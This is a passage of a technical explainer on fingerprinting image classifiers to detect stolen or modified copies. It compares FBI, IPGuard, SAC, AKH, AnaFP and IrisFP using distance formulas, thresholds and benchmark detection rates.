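A model that is right on half the images has an entropy of 1 bit per answer, like a fair coin. A model that is right on 30% has an entropy of 0.881 bits, and one that is always right has an entropy of 0. The joint entropy applies the same formula to pairs of answers. In the example, the pairs occur with frequencies 0.65, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.05, which gives 1.336 bits. The mutual information also equals the sum of the two individual entropies minus the joint entropy, or 0.881 + 0.881 − 1.336 = 0.426 bits.

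In the journal version, Maho and colleagues define the distance between two models as

D = 1 − I / H(Y, Z),

where H(Y, Z) is the joint entropy. This is known as the Rajski distance. *An information theoretic necessary condition for perfect reconstruction* (2023) describes it with two overlapping circles. The area of each circle is one model's entropy, the overlap is the mutual information, and the area that the circles cover together is the joint entropy. The distance is the share of the covered area that lies outside the overlap.

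The 2022 preprint uses a different formula, dividing by the smaller of the two individual entropies. *Model Fingerprinting with Benign Inputs*, a short conference version by Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, also uses the smaller entropy and calls the result a "pseudo-distance". The table compares the formulas on the example and on two other sets of counts.

| | Example | Independent | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
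| Both wrong | 65 | 49 | 0 |
| Both right | 25 | 9 | 0 |
| Only the known model right | 5 | 21 | 30 |
| Only the suspect right | 5 | 21 | 70 |
| Share of images on which they agree | 90% | 58% | 0% |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.426 | 0 | 0.881 |
| Distance, journal version | 0.68 | 1 | 0 |
| Distance, preprint | 0.52 | 1 | 0 |

In the middle column, each model is right on 30% of the images. If the models were right independently of each other, both would be right on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the images and both wrong on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. The counts match these shares exactly, so the distance is 1 even though the models agree on 58% of the images.

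The method uses mutual information instead of counting matches because unrelated models can agree by chance. Suppose two independent models are each right on 380 of 400 easy images. On average, both will be right on 361 and both wrong on 1, so they agree on 90.5% of the images. The two models in the first column agree slightly less often, yet the distance between them is 0.68, compared with 1 for the independent pair.

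In the last column, the suspect is right exactly when the known model is wrong, yet its distance is 0, the same as a perfect copy's. This happens because mutual information measures any dependence, whether from agreement or opposition, and each model's answers can be fully predicted from the other's. It is unlikely to cause a false accusation, since a competent rival's model won't fail on precisely the pictures that the known model gets right. A tester can still rule it out by checking that the two models agree more often than chance predicts.

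The two formulas usually rank suspects in much the same order when answers are single labels, but they can differ more when answers are longer. Suppose the known model ranks the reference class first on 50 images, ranks it second on 25 and leaves it out on 25. The suspect ranks it first on the same 50 images and leaves it out on the other 50. The known model's answer determines the suspect's, but not the reverse. The entropies are 1.5 bits and 1 bit, the joint entropy is 1.5 bits and the mutual information is 1 bit. The preprint's distance is therefore 0, as if the models were identical, and the journal's is 0.33.

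The preprint's formula can also put two models at a distance of 0 from a third and at a distance of 1 from each other. The Rajski distance can't, because it satisfies the triangle inequality, which means the distance between two models is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. This matters for grouping many models into families, but much less for testing one suspect model.

### Setting the threshold

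A distance as large as 0.68 can still indicate a copy, because it is judged only against the distances between unrelated models. If two unrelated models were independent and each right on 30 of 100 images, the journal's distance would fall below about 0.98 only 5% of the time. In practice unrelated models are somewhat alike, so the threshold for flagging a suspect has to be lower. Maho and colleagues set it by measuring the distance between every suspect and the 34 families it did not belong to, then choosing the threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of these pairs.

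The tester can't instead set the threshold by choosing what share of copies to catch, because nothing limits how far a modification can move a model. Knowing the models' accuracy doesn't limit the distance either. Two models that are each right on 30 of 100 images could both be wrong on anywhere from 40 to 70 of them. The distance is 1 if both are wrong on 49 images and 0 if both are wrong on 70.

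If the accuracies differ, the distance has a lower limit instead. Suppose a thief trains the copy further and it then gets 50 of the images right, including all 30 that the known model got right. The journal's distance is then 0.73, higher than in the first example, because any change in the answers raises it, even an improvement.

### Which member should represent the family?

The suspect may be any variant, but the tester compares it with one representative of the family. In the preprint, Maho and colleagues tried the member closest to the original, the one at the median distance from it and the one farthest away. For a whole family, the closest member is the original itself. For a narrower family, such as all the pruned versions of one model, the original isn't a member. These are the shares of copies detected with 100 images and single-label answers, at 5% false positives:

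| Representative | Whole family | One type of modification |
|---|---|---|
| Closest to the original | 91.1% | 95.5% |
| Median | 79.5% | 96.9% |
| Farthest | 28.4% | 84.8% |

The best representative of a family lies near its centre, because two variants on opposite sides of the original can be far from each other even when both are close to it. This suits an owner, who has the original and doesn't need to guess how the thief changed it.

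### Which images to send

An image that every model gets right doesn't help to tell them apart. An image that is too hard doesn't help either, because even a light modification can change the answer at random. Maho and colleagues tried four ways of choosing 100 images. These are the preprint's detection rates, again with single labels and 5% false positives:

| Images | Whole family | One type of modification |
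|---|---|---|
| Random | 79.4% | 85.4% |
| 50% right, 50% wrong | 89.2% | 94.1% |
| 30% right, 70% wrong | 91.1% | 96.6% |
| Images on which models disagree most | 95.2% | 99.8% |

A tester can make the mixed batches with only the known model and labeled images, because "right" and "wrong" refer to that model's predictions. To find the images with the most disagreement, the tester runs many models on every image and computes the entropy of the labels they predict. If ten models all predict "tabby cat", the entropy is 0. If five predict "tabby cat" and five predict "fox", it is 1 bit, and if all ten predictions differ, it is 3.3 bits. The tester then draws the batch from the images with the highest entropy.

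The 95.2% probably overstates somewhat how well this last method works. Maho and colleagues chose the images using the same models they tested, so the images were good at separating the unrelated models in that collection. A rival's network from outside the collection may be harder to distinguish.

They also varied the mix of right and wrong answers in finer steps. Some of the results are:

| Known model's answers | 50 images | 100 images | 200 images |
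|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 5% right, 95% wrong | 85.4% | 84.8% | 87.1% |
| 30% right, 70% wrong | 82.7% | 91.7% | 96.6% |
| 50% right, 50% wrong | 79.7% | 89.2% | 95.4% |
| 80% right, 20% wrong | 41.8% | 83.6% | 89.6% |
| 95% right, 5% wrong | 21.7% | 57.2% | 78.5% |
| All right | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The test fails almost completely when the known model's answers are all right or all wrong. Its answers are then constant and have an entropy of 0, so the mutual information is also 0 whatever the suspect does. If the suspect is an exact copy, its answers are constant too, and both formulas require dividing 0 by 0. In the journal version, Maho and colleagues therefore make sure that every model gets at least one image in the batch right and at least one wrong.

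This failure occurs because reducing the labels to ranks discards the information in the wrong labels. FBI needs both correct and incorrect classifications.

Images that the known model mostly gets wrong provide that contrast much better than images it mostly gets right. With batches of 50 images, the test detected 85.4% of the copies when the known model got 5% of the images right, and 21.7% when it got 95% right. The likely reason is that most classifiers succeed on the images the known model gets right, so those images provide little evidence of where a suspect came from. On images the known model gets wrong, unrelated models often succeed, while copies usually fail too.

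### Results for each modification

With a single overall threshold, some modifications hid a copy better than others. These are the preprint's results for 100 images and single labels:

| Modification | Random images | 30% right, 70% wrong | Most disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half precision | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pruning, whole filters | 91.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Pruning, last layer | 90.7% | 95.8% | 100% |
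| Pruning, all layers | 69.5% | 89.5% | 93.7% |
| Fine-tuning, last layer | 91.4% | 97.1% | 97.1% |
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 85.3% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| JPEG compression of the input | 92.7% | 94.7% | 98.8% |
| Fewer colour levels in the input | 88.0% | 95.4% | 99.4% |
| Stronger contrast in the input | 77.4% | 90.3% | 100% |
| Randomized smoothing | 48.7% | 79.1% | 85.6% |

Maho and colleagues' conclusion that no modification lowers the detection rate below 85% is true only for the images with the most disagreement. With the 30/70 mix, which an owner with a single model could use, one in five smoothed copies escapes detection. Smoothing takes a vote over noisy versions of each image, which weakens the link between the copy's mistakes and the original's.

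These variants are "unknown" in that the tester compares the suspect only with the original and never needs the variant's stored answers. They still come from the same fairly mild set as before, which excludes model extraction. The 1,081 positive cases include the 35 originals, which have a distance of 0 from themselves. Leaving them out would lower the overall rates by less than one percentage point. The false positive rate is less certain. It is 5% by construction, because Maho and colleagues set the threshold on the same unrelated models they used to measure the rate.

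### Why longer answers need more images

On a closed list of models, answers with five classes were far more useful than single labels. Here they gave no such advantage in the preprint. The copies detected with the 30/70 mix were:

| Answer | 20 images | 50 images | 100 images | 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label | 55.0% | 83.4% | 91.1% | 98.7% |
| Three classes | 47.9% | 81.4% | 90.3% | 97.9% |
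| Five classes | 39.3% | 78.2% | 88.2% | 97.2% |

Maho and colleagues explain that the tester has to estimate (k + 1)² probabilities from the same number of images. The effect on mutual information is easy to calculate, because small samples make unrelated models look linked.

The independent pair's counts of 49, 9, 21 and 21 would vary by chance in a real batch. If both models happened to be wrong on 51 images and right on 11, with 19 in each of the other cells, the estimated mutual information would be 0.006 bits. If the counts moved the other way, to 47, 7, 23 and 23, it would be 0.007 bits. The true value is 0 and mutual information can't be negative, so any error makes the estimate too high.

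To find the average error, let n be the count in a cell of the table and e the count that independence would predict from the row and column totals. With L images and natural logarithms,

L × I = Σ n ln(n / e).

Writing n = e + d, where d is small, makes each term approximately d + d²/(2e). The differences d add up to 0, which leaves

L × I ≈ ½ Σ d²/e.

The sum on the right is the chi-squared statistic, the standard measure of how far a table of counts departs from independence. Its average under independence equals the number of cells that can vary freely once the totals are fixed. In a table with k + 1 rows and k + 1 columns, that number is k². The average estimate for two unrelated models is therefore

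I ≈ k² / (2L) nats,

where a nat is the unit that natural logarithms give, equal to 1.44 bits. *Estimating the Directed Information and Testing for Causality* (2015) includes a proof of the corresponding result for successive states of a random process: for large samples, 2L times the estimate follows a chi-squared distribution. The same distribution gives the level that 5% of unrelated models would exceed.

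The table applies these formulas to 100 images. The last two columns show how many queries Maho and colleagues needed to detect 95% of the copies in each version of their work.

| Classes in answer | Average for unrelated models (bits) | Level exceeded by 5% of them (bits) | Queries for 95%, preprint | Queries for 95%, journal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.028 | 160 | 150 |
| 3 | 0.065 | 0.122 | 200 | 110 |
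| 5 | 0.180 | 0.272 | 250 | 140 |

With five classes, an unrelated model appears to share 25 times as much information as with one, and a copy has to share about ten times as much to stand out. Reducing the bias to the single-label level would take 2,500 images instead of 100, but detecting a copy takes far fewer than 2,500 because a longer answer also carries more genuine information about it. The formula probably also exaggerates the bias for long answers. Accurate models seldom rank the right class fourth or fifth, so many cells of the table stay nearly empty and add little to the bias.

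The journal's figures reverse part of the preprint's ranking. In the journal version, Maho and colleagues found single labels best only when they sent few images. Answers with three classes then took the lead, and all three kinds of answer performed about equally by about 500 queries. The two versions differ in the formula for the distance and in the rule that every model must have at least one right and one wrong answer, and either change could explain the reversal. Longer answers need more data before they give an advantage, but whether they do so at 100 queries seems to depend on details of the method.

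FBI can't simply use the labels themselves, as an extreme case shows. Suppose the known model gives 100 different labels to 100 images, and so does the suspect. Each label from one model then occurs with only one label from the other, so each model's labels appear to predict the other's perfectly. The estimated mutual information is 6.6 bits, equal to the joint entropy, and the distance is 0, even if the models disagree on every image.

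Statisticians typically correct the estimate by subtracting its expected bias. *Ranking by Dependence* (2012) gives this bias as the number of free cells divided by twice the sample size, the same quantity as above. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) recommends a corrected estimate when testing for independence, especially with samples of up to 200, the range FBI works in. The formulas in all versions of FBI use the uncorrected estimate.

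The correction would probably change FBI's detection rates very little. The bias is about the same for every unrelated model tested with the same number of images, so a threshold set on such models already allows for it. The random spread around the average also grows with k, and subtracting a constant doesn't reduce it.

The bias matters if the tester sets the threshold with one number of images and tests with another. Suppose unrelated models gave independent labels, and the tester used 500 images and single labels to set a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of unrelated models. With only 20 images, the same threshold would wrongly flag roughly 70% of them.

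### Naming the family or abstaining

To identify a suspect, the tester measures its distance from the original model of every known family and names the closest family. If even the smallest distance is above the threshold, the tester abstains, because the suspect probably belongs to an unknown family. In the journal version, the tester also abstains when several families tie for the smallest distance, which happens mostly when the tester uses few images.

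The threshold has to be stricter than for detection. If an unrelated suspect had a 5% chance of falling below the threshold for each of 30 families, and the chances were independent, it would match at least one of them 79% of the time. To keep the overall error at 5%, the chance for each family would have to be about 0.17%.

Maho and colleagues tested this by treating 30 of their 35 families as known and the other five as unknown. They repeated the test 20 times, leaving out different families. They set the threshold so that the tester wrongly named a family for 5% of the suspects from unknown families, and they used the images with the most disagreement.

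In the preprint, when the suspect's family was known and the suspect returned one label, the tester named the right family 66.7% of the time with 50 images, 81.3% with 100 and 91.8% with 500. The rate was lower when the suspect returned more labels. With 100 images, it was 37.6% for three labels and 48.0% for five, and with 500 images it was 79.1% and 82.0%. In both versions, Maho and colleagues estimate that identification takes about four times as many queries as detection for the same performance. Testing the families one after another would take about 3,000 queries on average.

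Nearly all the failures with large batches are abstentions, where the test doesn't name a model. The success rate stops rising at about 300 queries, with about 10% of the suspects still unidentified. According to the journal version, the test names no wrong models after 200 queries. More images make each distance estimate more precise, but they don't bring a heavily changed variant closer to its original, so some variants stay above the threshold.

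A tester who is sure that the suspect belongs to one of the listed families can drop the threshold and always name the closest one. The success rate is then 92.8% with 100 queries and 98.2% with 500 in the preprint, and 94.7% and 99.1% in the journal version. These higher figures apply only when the tester knows the list is complete, because without a threshold every suspect from an unlisted family gets a wrong name.

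Once the tester has the right family, they try to work out how the thief modified the model. Maho and colleagues made 700 new variants with randomly chosen settings and sorted them into six types of modification: randomized smoothing, JPEG compression, fewer colour levels, and three kinds of pruning. Random guessing would be right one time in six. In the preprint, with single labels and the median variant representing each type, the tester identified the correct type 70.9% of the time with 100 images and 73.7% with 500.

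They raised these rates to 76.1% and 82.5% by giving each type two representatives, the median variant and the one closest to the original, and using the smaller of the two distances. This helps because a heavily modified suspect may resemble a milder variant of the same type more than it resembles the original. Most of the remaining errors involved light modifications. A lightly pruned model and a lightly compressed one are both almost identical to the original, so their answers hardly differ from each other.

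### Classifiers that are almost never wrong

FBI relies on images that the known model misclassifies, and an excellent classifier misclassifies few. A batch of 100 images in the 30/70 mix requires 70 such images. If the model is wrong on 20% of images, as many ImageNet classifiers are, the tester will find 70 among about 350 labelled images. At an error rate of 1%, the tester needs about 7,000 labelled images, and at 0.1%, about 70,000. A perfect classifier misclassifies nothing, so its entropy is 0 on any batch and the distance is undefined or meaningless.

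Longer answers don't solve this problem, because a classifier that always ranks the correct class first gives an answer of 1 for every image, however many classes it lists. Maho and colleagues argue that near-perfect accuracy occurs mainly on easy tasks, where a model is worth less and theft matters less. This argument is reasonable for ImageNet but less convincing for a specialised classifier, such as one that inspects parts on a production line, which may be highly accurate and expensive to build.

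## Do ordinary images work better than adversarial ones?

FBI's photographs need no crafting, but that is only an advantage if they detect copies about as well as adversarial images do. In their 2022 preprint, Maho and colleagues ran FBI and IPGuard on the same collection of ImageNet models. Each suspect returned a single label per image, and each method's threshold wrongly flagged 5% of unrelated models. These are the shares of copies detected:

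| Probes | 100 queries | 200 queries |
|---|---|---|
| IPGuard | 66.9% | 72.7% |
| FBI, random images | 79.4% | 91.5% |
| FBI, 30% right, 70% wrong | 91.1% | 97.4% |
| FBI, images with most disagreement | 95.2% | 97.6% |

Even random photographs beat IPGuard. Doubling the number of queries added 12 points for random photographs but only 6 for IPGuard, so IPGuard's misses were probably not due to an unlucky choice of probes. More probes near the boundary won't help if a modification changes the labels of nearly all images there.

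### Where IPGuard failed

The gap depends heavily on what the thief did to the model. With 100 queries, the detection rates were:

| Modification | IPGuard | FBI, most disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Half precision | 100% | 100% |
| JPEG compression of the input | 100% | 98.8% |
| Pruning, last layer | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning, last layer | 92.3% | 97.1% |
| Pruning, whole filters | 89.2% | 100% |
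| Pruning, all layers | 72.7% | 93.7% |
| Stronger contrast in the input | 27.3% | 100% |
| Randomized smoothing | 26.1% | 85.6% |
| Fewer colour levels in the input | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 0.5% | 94.1% |

IPGuard did better than FBI's random images on JPEG compression, last-layer fine-tuning, last-layer pruning and pruning across all layers. Its low total comes mostly from the last four rows. Maho and colleagues' explanation for the smoothing result is that a vote over noisy copies "crumples" the decision boundary, so an image placed close to it can easily land on the wrong side.

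The result for full fine-tuning is stranger, because the 0.5% detection rate is a tenth of the false positive rate. The test flagged unrelated models more often than it flagged these copies. Yet when Cao and colleagues introduced IPGuard, its images matched on every fine-tuned copy. The difference may be because Maho and colleagues replaced the attack that makes the images. Cao and colleagues got some of their best results with the slow Carlini–Wagner attack, while Maho and colleagues used the faster boundary projection attack, which takes only 50 steps. Maho and colleagues report that the two attacks perform similarly, but a search for the smallest possible change tends to stop just past the boundary, where even a slight shift can undo the new label.

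The choice of modifications also makes the test harder for adversarial probes. Of the 33 settings, 19 alter the image before it reaches the network, and Maho and colleagues chose modifications already known as defences against adversarial examples. If we weight each detection rate by the number of copies of that kind, about four fifths of the copies that IPGuard missed had altered inputs. Among copies with altered weights, IPGuard detected roughly 82%, compared with 86% for random photographs and 96% for the 30/70 mix.

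So random photographs lose most of their advantage when the thief changes only the weights, while well-chosen photographs lose only some of theirs. A thief can compress or smooth inputs very easily, though, so an owner can't ignore the other rows. Maho and colleagues also designed one of the two methods they compared, which is a reason to look for tests by other teams.

### Which pictures get the same answer

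FBI compares two models' answers one picture at a time. Guan, Liang and He (2022), in *Are You Stealing My Model?*, instead compare how each model's answers to different pictures relate to each other. Their method, SAC (sample correlation), assumes that two pictures with similar outputs in the original model will also have similar outputs in a copy.

Let oᵢ be a model's output for picture i, written as a list of class probabilities. For every pair of pictures, the tester computes

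Cᵢⱼ = cos(oᵢ, oⱼ),

the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when they are proportional and 0 when they have no class in common. With n pictures, this gives a table of n × n numbers for each model. The distance between the known model and the suspect is the average difference between their tables,

Σ |Cᵢⱼ − C′ᵢⱼ| / n²,

and the tester flags the suspect if the distance is below a threshold.

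If the service returns only labels, the tester treats each label as a list with nearly all its probability on one class. The cosine is then about 1 for two pictures with the same label and about 0 otherwise. Suppose the known model mislabels four pictures, and the tester sends them to a stolen copy retrained to recognise vehicles and to an unrelated animal classifier:

| Picture | Known model | Retrained copy | Unrelated model |
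|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog | van | dog |
| 2 | dog | van | fox |
| 3 | fox | bus | fox |
| 4 | cat | car | cat |

The copy repeats none of the known model's labels, but it groups the pictures the same way, so its distance is 0. The unrelated model repeats three of the four labels, but it separates pictures 1 and 2 and groups 2 with 3. Each of these differences changes two of the 16 entries in the table, so the distance is 4/16, or 0.25. IPGuard can't test a copy like this one, because the labels it checks for no longer exist.

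Results are less consistent for real retrained copies. When Guan and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 classifier on ten classes of CIFAR-100, SAC had an AUC of 1.0 when it used output probabilities. With labels alone, its AUC was 0.9 if the thief had retrained only the last layer and 0.0 if the thief had retrained every layer. An AUC of 0.0 means that every copy looked less like the original than every unrelated network did.

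Guan and colleagues chose the pictures in two ways. The first, SAC-w, trains several networks on the known model's outputs and keeps ordinary photographs that the known model and all of these networks misclassify. The second, SAC-m, cuts a patch from one photograph, pastes it into another and sometimes flips the result. The collage is not an ordinary image, but making it requires no gradients or extra networks. Both methods avoid pictures that are easy to classify.

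The AUCs below are for copies that Guan and colleagues made by extraction from the known CIFAR-10 model's labels:

| Copy | IPGuard | Conferrable examples | SAC-w | SAC-m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the labels | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Then trained on adversarial examples | 0.54 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its answer when someone slightly changes the pixels, but crafted probes depend on the network responding to such changes. The training lowered the accuracy of copies that shared the original's VGG design by about 2.6 points. The relations between answers to harder images mostly remained.

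SAC's performance depends on the choice of images as well as the formula. When Guan and colleagues used 100 ordinary photographs that they hadn't selected for difficulty, its AUC fell to 0.88 on the first kind of copy and 0.78 on the second. *Sample Correlation for Fingerprinting Deep Face Recognition* (2024) presents a later version that uses JPEG-compressed images and needed only 25 to 50 of them to detect several kinds of theft.

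### Repeating the known model's mistakes

Godinot and colleagues propose a much simpler test for checking a suspect without a list. The test, called the Anna Karenina Heuristic (AKH), flags a suspect that repeats the known model's wrong labels on ordinary images. Accurate classifiers mostly agree when they are right, so their mistakes are more distinctive. The name comes from Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike, while each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way.

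For any suspect model that isn't an exact copy of the known model, the lower limit on disagreement was d ≥ (D − e′) / e. Here d is the share of the known model's errors on which the two models disagree, D is the share of all images on which they disagree, and e and e′ are the error rates of the known model and the suspect.

Suppose the known model is 80% accurate, the suspect is 78% accurate, and they disagree on 30% of images. Among 1,000 images, the known model gets 200 wrong, the suspect gets 220 wrong, and they disagree on 300. When they disagree on an image that the known model gets right, the suspect must be wrong, so at most 220 of the disagreements can be of this kind. The remaining disagreements, at least 80, must be among the known model's 200 errors. An image that the known model gets wrong therefore exposes the difference at least 40% of the time, compared with 30% for a random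 image.

The true minimum is higher, because the proof allows a combination that can't occur. If all 220 of the suspect's errors fell on images the known model gets right, the suspect would be right on all 200 images the known model gets wrong, and the two would disagree on 420 images, not 300.

A more careful count uses the models' combined total of 420 errors. Every disagreement involves at least one error, since two models that are both right can't disagree. A shared wrong label involves two errors and no disagreement. The 300 disagreements therefore leave at most 120 errors, or 60 shared wrong labels. The models must disagree on at least 140 of the known model's 200 errors, which is 70%. In general,

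d ≥ (D + e − e′) / 2e.

For the ImageNet networks that Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained, this version guarantees disagreement on about 32% of a network's errors, while the published bound gives no guarantee. The measured disagreement was 44.8%.

The difference also matters when the tester sends several images. Godinot and colleagues suggest deciding by majority vote and say that this reduces errors exponentially. For an unrelated model, that holds only if the model disagrees on more than half of the images, which the 70% guarantee ensures but the 40% one doesn't.

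AKH and FBI both rely on the known model's mistakes, but FBI does not use the specific wrong label a model gave. Suppose the tester sends 100 images that the known model gets wrong. A copy gets 95 of them wrong and gives the same label as the known model on 90, while an unrelated model gets 80 wrong and gives the same label on 45. AKH can distinguish the two by their number of matching labels, but FBI gets no information from a batch in which the known model has no correct answers. In a mixed batch, FBI also uses images that both models get right, which AKH discards. AKH needs the true label of every image to find the mistakes, whereas FBI can work without true labels.

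### A benchmark with other kinds of theft

In a paper at the AI conference AAAI in 2025, Godinot and colleagues compared AKH with four published methods, including IPGuard and SAC, and with a test on random ordinary images.

Unlike IPGuard, ModelDiff (2021) sends the model each photograph along with an adversarial version of it and records how much the answer changes. The pattern of changes is the fingerprint, so a copy doesn't have to repeat any particular label to match.

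Zest (2022) makes many versions of each photograph from its component patches, a technique taken from LIME, a tool for finding which parts of a picture a classifier relies on. Zest doesn't need adversarial images, but it normally requires 1,000 to 128,000 queries. A third method, DeepJudge (2022), makes adversarial images from test or training pictures and combines several measures of similarity. Owners can use it with either black-box or white-box access to the suspect. Godinot and colleagues included DeepJudge in their survey of methods but did not test it.

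The models came from two existing collections. ModelReuse contains classifiers of flowers and dog breeds, and SACBench contains the CIFAR-10 classifiers that Guan and colleagues made to test SAC. With 100 queries and 5% false positives, these are the shares of copies that each method detected:

| Method | 8-bit or similar weights | Moved to a new task | Pruned | Extracted from probabilities | Extracted from labels | Extracted from labels, with adversarial training |
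|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPGuard | 100% | 100% | 94% | 64% | 12% | 2% |
| ModelDiff | 100% | 100% | 94% | 59% | 14% | 16% |
| Random images | 93% | 48% | 71% | 46% | 7% | 6% |
| SAC | 100% | 100% | 92% | 81% | 59% | 100% |
| Zest | 100% | 78% | 86% | 74% | 38% | 29% |
| AKH | 100% | 100% | 91% | 78% | 46% | 92% |

Every method also detected all the exact and fine-tuned copies. Godinot and colleagues did not run FBI, so the table can't show whether it would beat AKH or SAC.

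Random ordinary images did worst or nearly worst in every column. They detected 7% of the copies extracted from labels, hardly better than the 5% that guessing would detect. The advantage of SAC and AKH therefore comes from choosing images that the known model gets wrong, not from leaving the images unaltered.

Choosing between ordinary and adversarial images makes little difference when the thief has only modified the weights, though adversarial images detected slightly more of the pruned copies. Ordinary images work much better on extracted copies, which learn the known model's mistakes on ordinary pictures because the thief uses such pictures as queries.

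In the last column, SAC and AKH unexpectedly did better on adversarially trained copies than on plain ones, probably because only SACBench contains adversarially trained copies, whereas the column for plain label extraction covers both collections. Godinot and colleagues found SACBench unusually easy for methods based on mistakes. For each pair of models, they measured d, the share of the known model's errors on which the two disagree. The values for copies and for unrelated models were well separated in SACBench, so a method that looks only at mistakes should do well there, but they overlapped a great deal in ModelReuse. SACBench's models also varied less.

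This is one reason Godinot and colleagues call many fingerprinting tasks too easy. Another is that nearly every method gets a perfect score on exact, quantized and fine-tuned copies, so those tasks can't show which method is better. Averaging these scores with those from harder tasks hides the differences between methods. A method that detected every copy in five easy tasks and none in a sixth, harder task would still average 83%. Godinot and colleagues argue that researchers should treat detecting lightly modified copies and detecting extraction as separate problems, because extraction is much harder to detect and takes the thief far more effort.

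Even on an easy task, though, a perfect score in one study is weak evidence that the task is solved. IPGuard detected all the fine-tuned copies here, but only 0.5% of the fully fine-tuned ones in Maho and colleagues' test. "Fine-tuning" can mean anything from a brief adjustment to long retraining, and the two teams also used different datasets and different attacks to craft the images.

Godinot and colleagues also swapped parts between methods to make about a hundred new ones. The most useful swap for IPGuard was to start its search from images that the known model already got wrong, which raised its detection rate on ModelReuse by about ten points. An owner can therefore combine the two approaches by choosing images the model gets wrong and then crafting probes from them.

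Most methods improved with more queries, up to about 100 on SACBench and 50 on ModelReuse, then levelled off. SAC and ModelDiff got worse between 100 and 400 queries. Godinot and colleagues suspect that, with many images, the relations between answers start to look alike in any two models, which would shrink the gap between copies and unrelated networks.

### What the probes cost and who can make them

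Ordinary images have the clear advantage of requiring less access to the known model. FBI, AKH and SAC-m need only that model's answers, not its gradients, so they would suit a journalist who can query two companies' services but has neither model's weights.

Preparation times vary more widely. For CIFAR-10 classifiers, two teams measured:

| Method | Time to prepare the probes | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
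| SAC-m | 4 seconds | Guan and colleagues |
| AKH | 20 seconds | Yang and colleagues |
| IPGuard | 1 minute; 8 minutes | Yang and colleagues; Guan and colleagues |
| AnaFP | 33 minutes | Yang and colleagues |
| SAC-w | 40 minutes | Guan and colleagues |
| Universal perturbation | 4 hours 55 minutes | Yang and colleagues |
| Conferrable examples | 7 hours | Guan and colleagues |

The two figures for IPGuard show how much preparation time depends on the hardware and settings. Most of SAC-w's time goes into training extra networks, so a method that sends unmodified photographs can still be slow to prepare. FBI's best batches are also slow to prepare because they require many other models, although a random batch takes almost no preparation. All of this preparation is done only once.

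The two kinds of probe differ much less in how many queries they need. IPGuard, ModelDiff, SAC and AKH all worked with about 100 in the AAAI benchmark, and FBI needs a similar number. Zest needs more, so its results in that benchmark may be unfairly low because it was limited to 100 queries.

A thief who recognises a probe can refuse to answer it or give a false answer. Maho and colleagues point out that an operator could reject images that lie suspiciously close to a decision boundary. The best measurements of this risk concern fragile fingerprints, which check for tampering. Hoque and colleagues trained detectors that recognised five kinds of crafted probe with AUCs of at least 0.989. Once a provider filtered out the recognised probes, a check took at least 2,589 crafted images or 221 ordinary ones. These figures don't apply directly to ownership probes, which sit at different distances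 from the boundary and may be harder or easier to recognise.

Ordinary photographs can be conspicuous too. A batch of pictures that are difficult for most classifiers is unusual, and an operator who monitored each customer's queries might notice it. SAC-m's collages would stand out to anyone who looked at them. But honest customers also send difficult photographs, so a filter that blocked FBI's or AKH's probes would also block some legitimate queries.

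### The best case for crafted probes

Newer crafted probes do much better than IPGuard, which dates from 2019. AnaFP, which calculates how far past the decision boundary each image should lie, beat AKH by a wide margin when Yang and colleagues tested both in March 2026.

In the same month, Geng, Yang and colleagues (2026) reported that their method, *IrisFP*, also outperformed AKH. IrisFP places an image near the point where all the classes meet, rather than near a border between two classes. With ten classes, the search might aim for a probability of 30% for one class and about 8% for each of the others. The leading class is then about 22 points ahead of every other class, even though the image isn't deep inside that class's region. Geng and colleagues argue that this makes the label harder to change by modifying the model, while the image's position remains specific to the known model.

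The method then makes four slightly altered versions of each image, steering each version toward a randomly chosen class. A copy should reproduce most of the five labels, while an unrelated network will probably give all five nearly identical pictures the same label. The owner tests every group of five on nine copies and nine unrelated networks and keeps the 40 groups that best separate them, for a total of 200 queries.

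Each group has its own threshold. If μ is the average matching rate of a set of models on that group and σ is its spread, the threshold is

(μ₁/σ₁ + μ₂/σ₂) / (1/σ₁ + 1/σ₂),

where 1 stands for the copies and 2 for the unrelated networks. If copies match 80% of the time with a spread of 0.1, and unrelated networks match 20% of the time with a spread of 0.2, the threshold is (8 + 1) / (10 + 5), or 60%. That is closer to the copies' average because the copies vary less. The suspect counts as a copy if it passes enough of the 40 thresholds.

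These are some of the AUCs from the two studies. The last column is AnaFP for Yang and colleagues and IrisFP for Geng and colleagues:

| Test | IPGuard | AKH | New crafted method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.715 | 0.723 | 0.957 |
| Yang and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 0.725 | 0.802 | 0.893 |
| Geng and colleagues, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.675 | 0.710 | 0.893 |
| Geng and colleagues, CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.654 | 0.785 | 0.916 |
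| Geng and colleagues, TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.726 | 0.823 | 0.874 |
| Geng and colleagues, TinyImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 0.778 | 0.806 | 0.887 |

Geng and colleagues tested 11 combinations of dataset and network design, with 200 queries for every method. IPGuard, which uses an older kind of crafted image, scored 0.69 on average. AKH, which uses ordinary pictures that the network gets wrong, scored 0.81, and IrisFP, which uses a newer kind of crafted image, scored 0.91. The three methods ranked in this order, from lowest to highest, in all 11 combinations.

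The methods use the same number of queries, but AnaFP and IrisFP also tune their probes using a collection of copies and unrelated networks, while AKH uses no other models. IrisFP's collection includes fine-tuned, distilled and adversarially trained copies, which are three of the six modifications in the test. An owner could run the known model's mistakes through the same collection and keep only those that copies repeat and unrelated networks don't, but neither study tried this. Some of the new methods' lead may therefore come from how they select probes rather than how they craft them.

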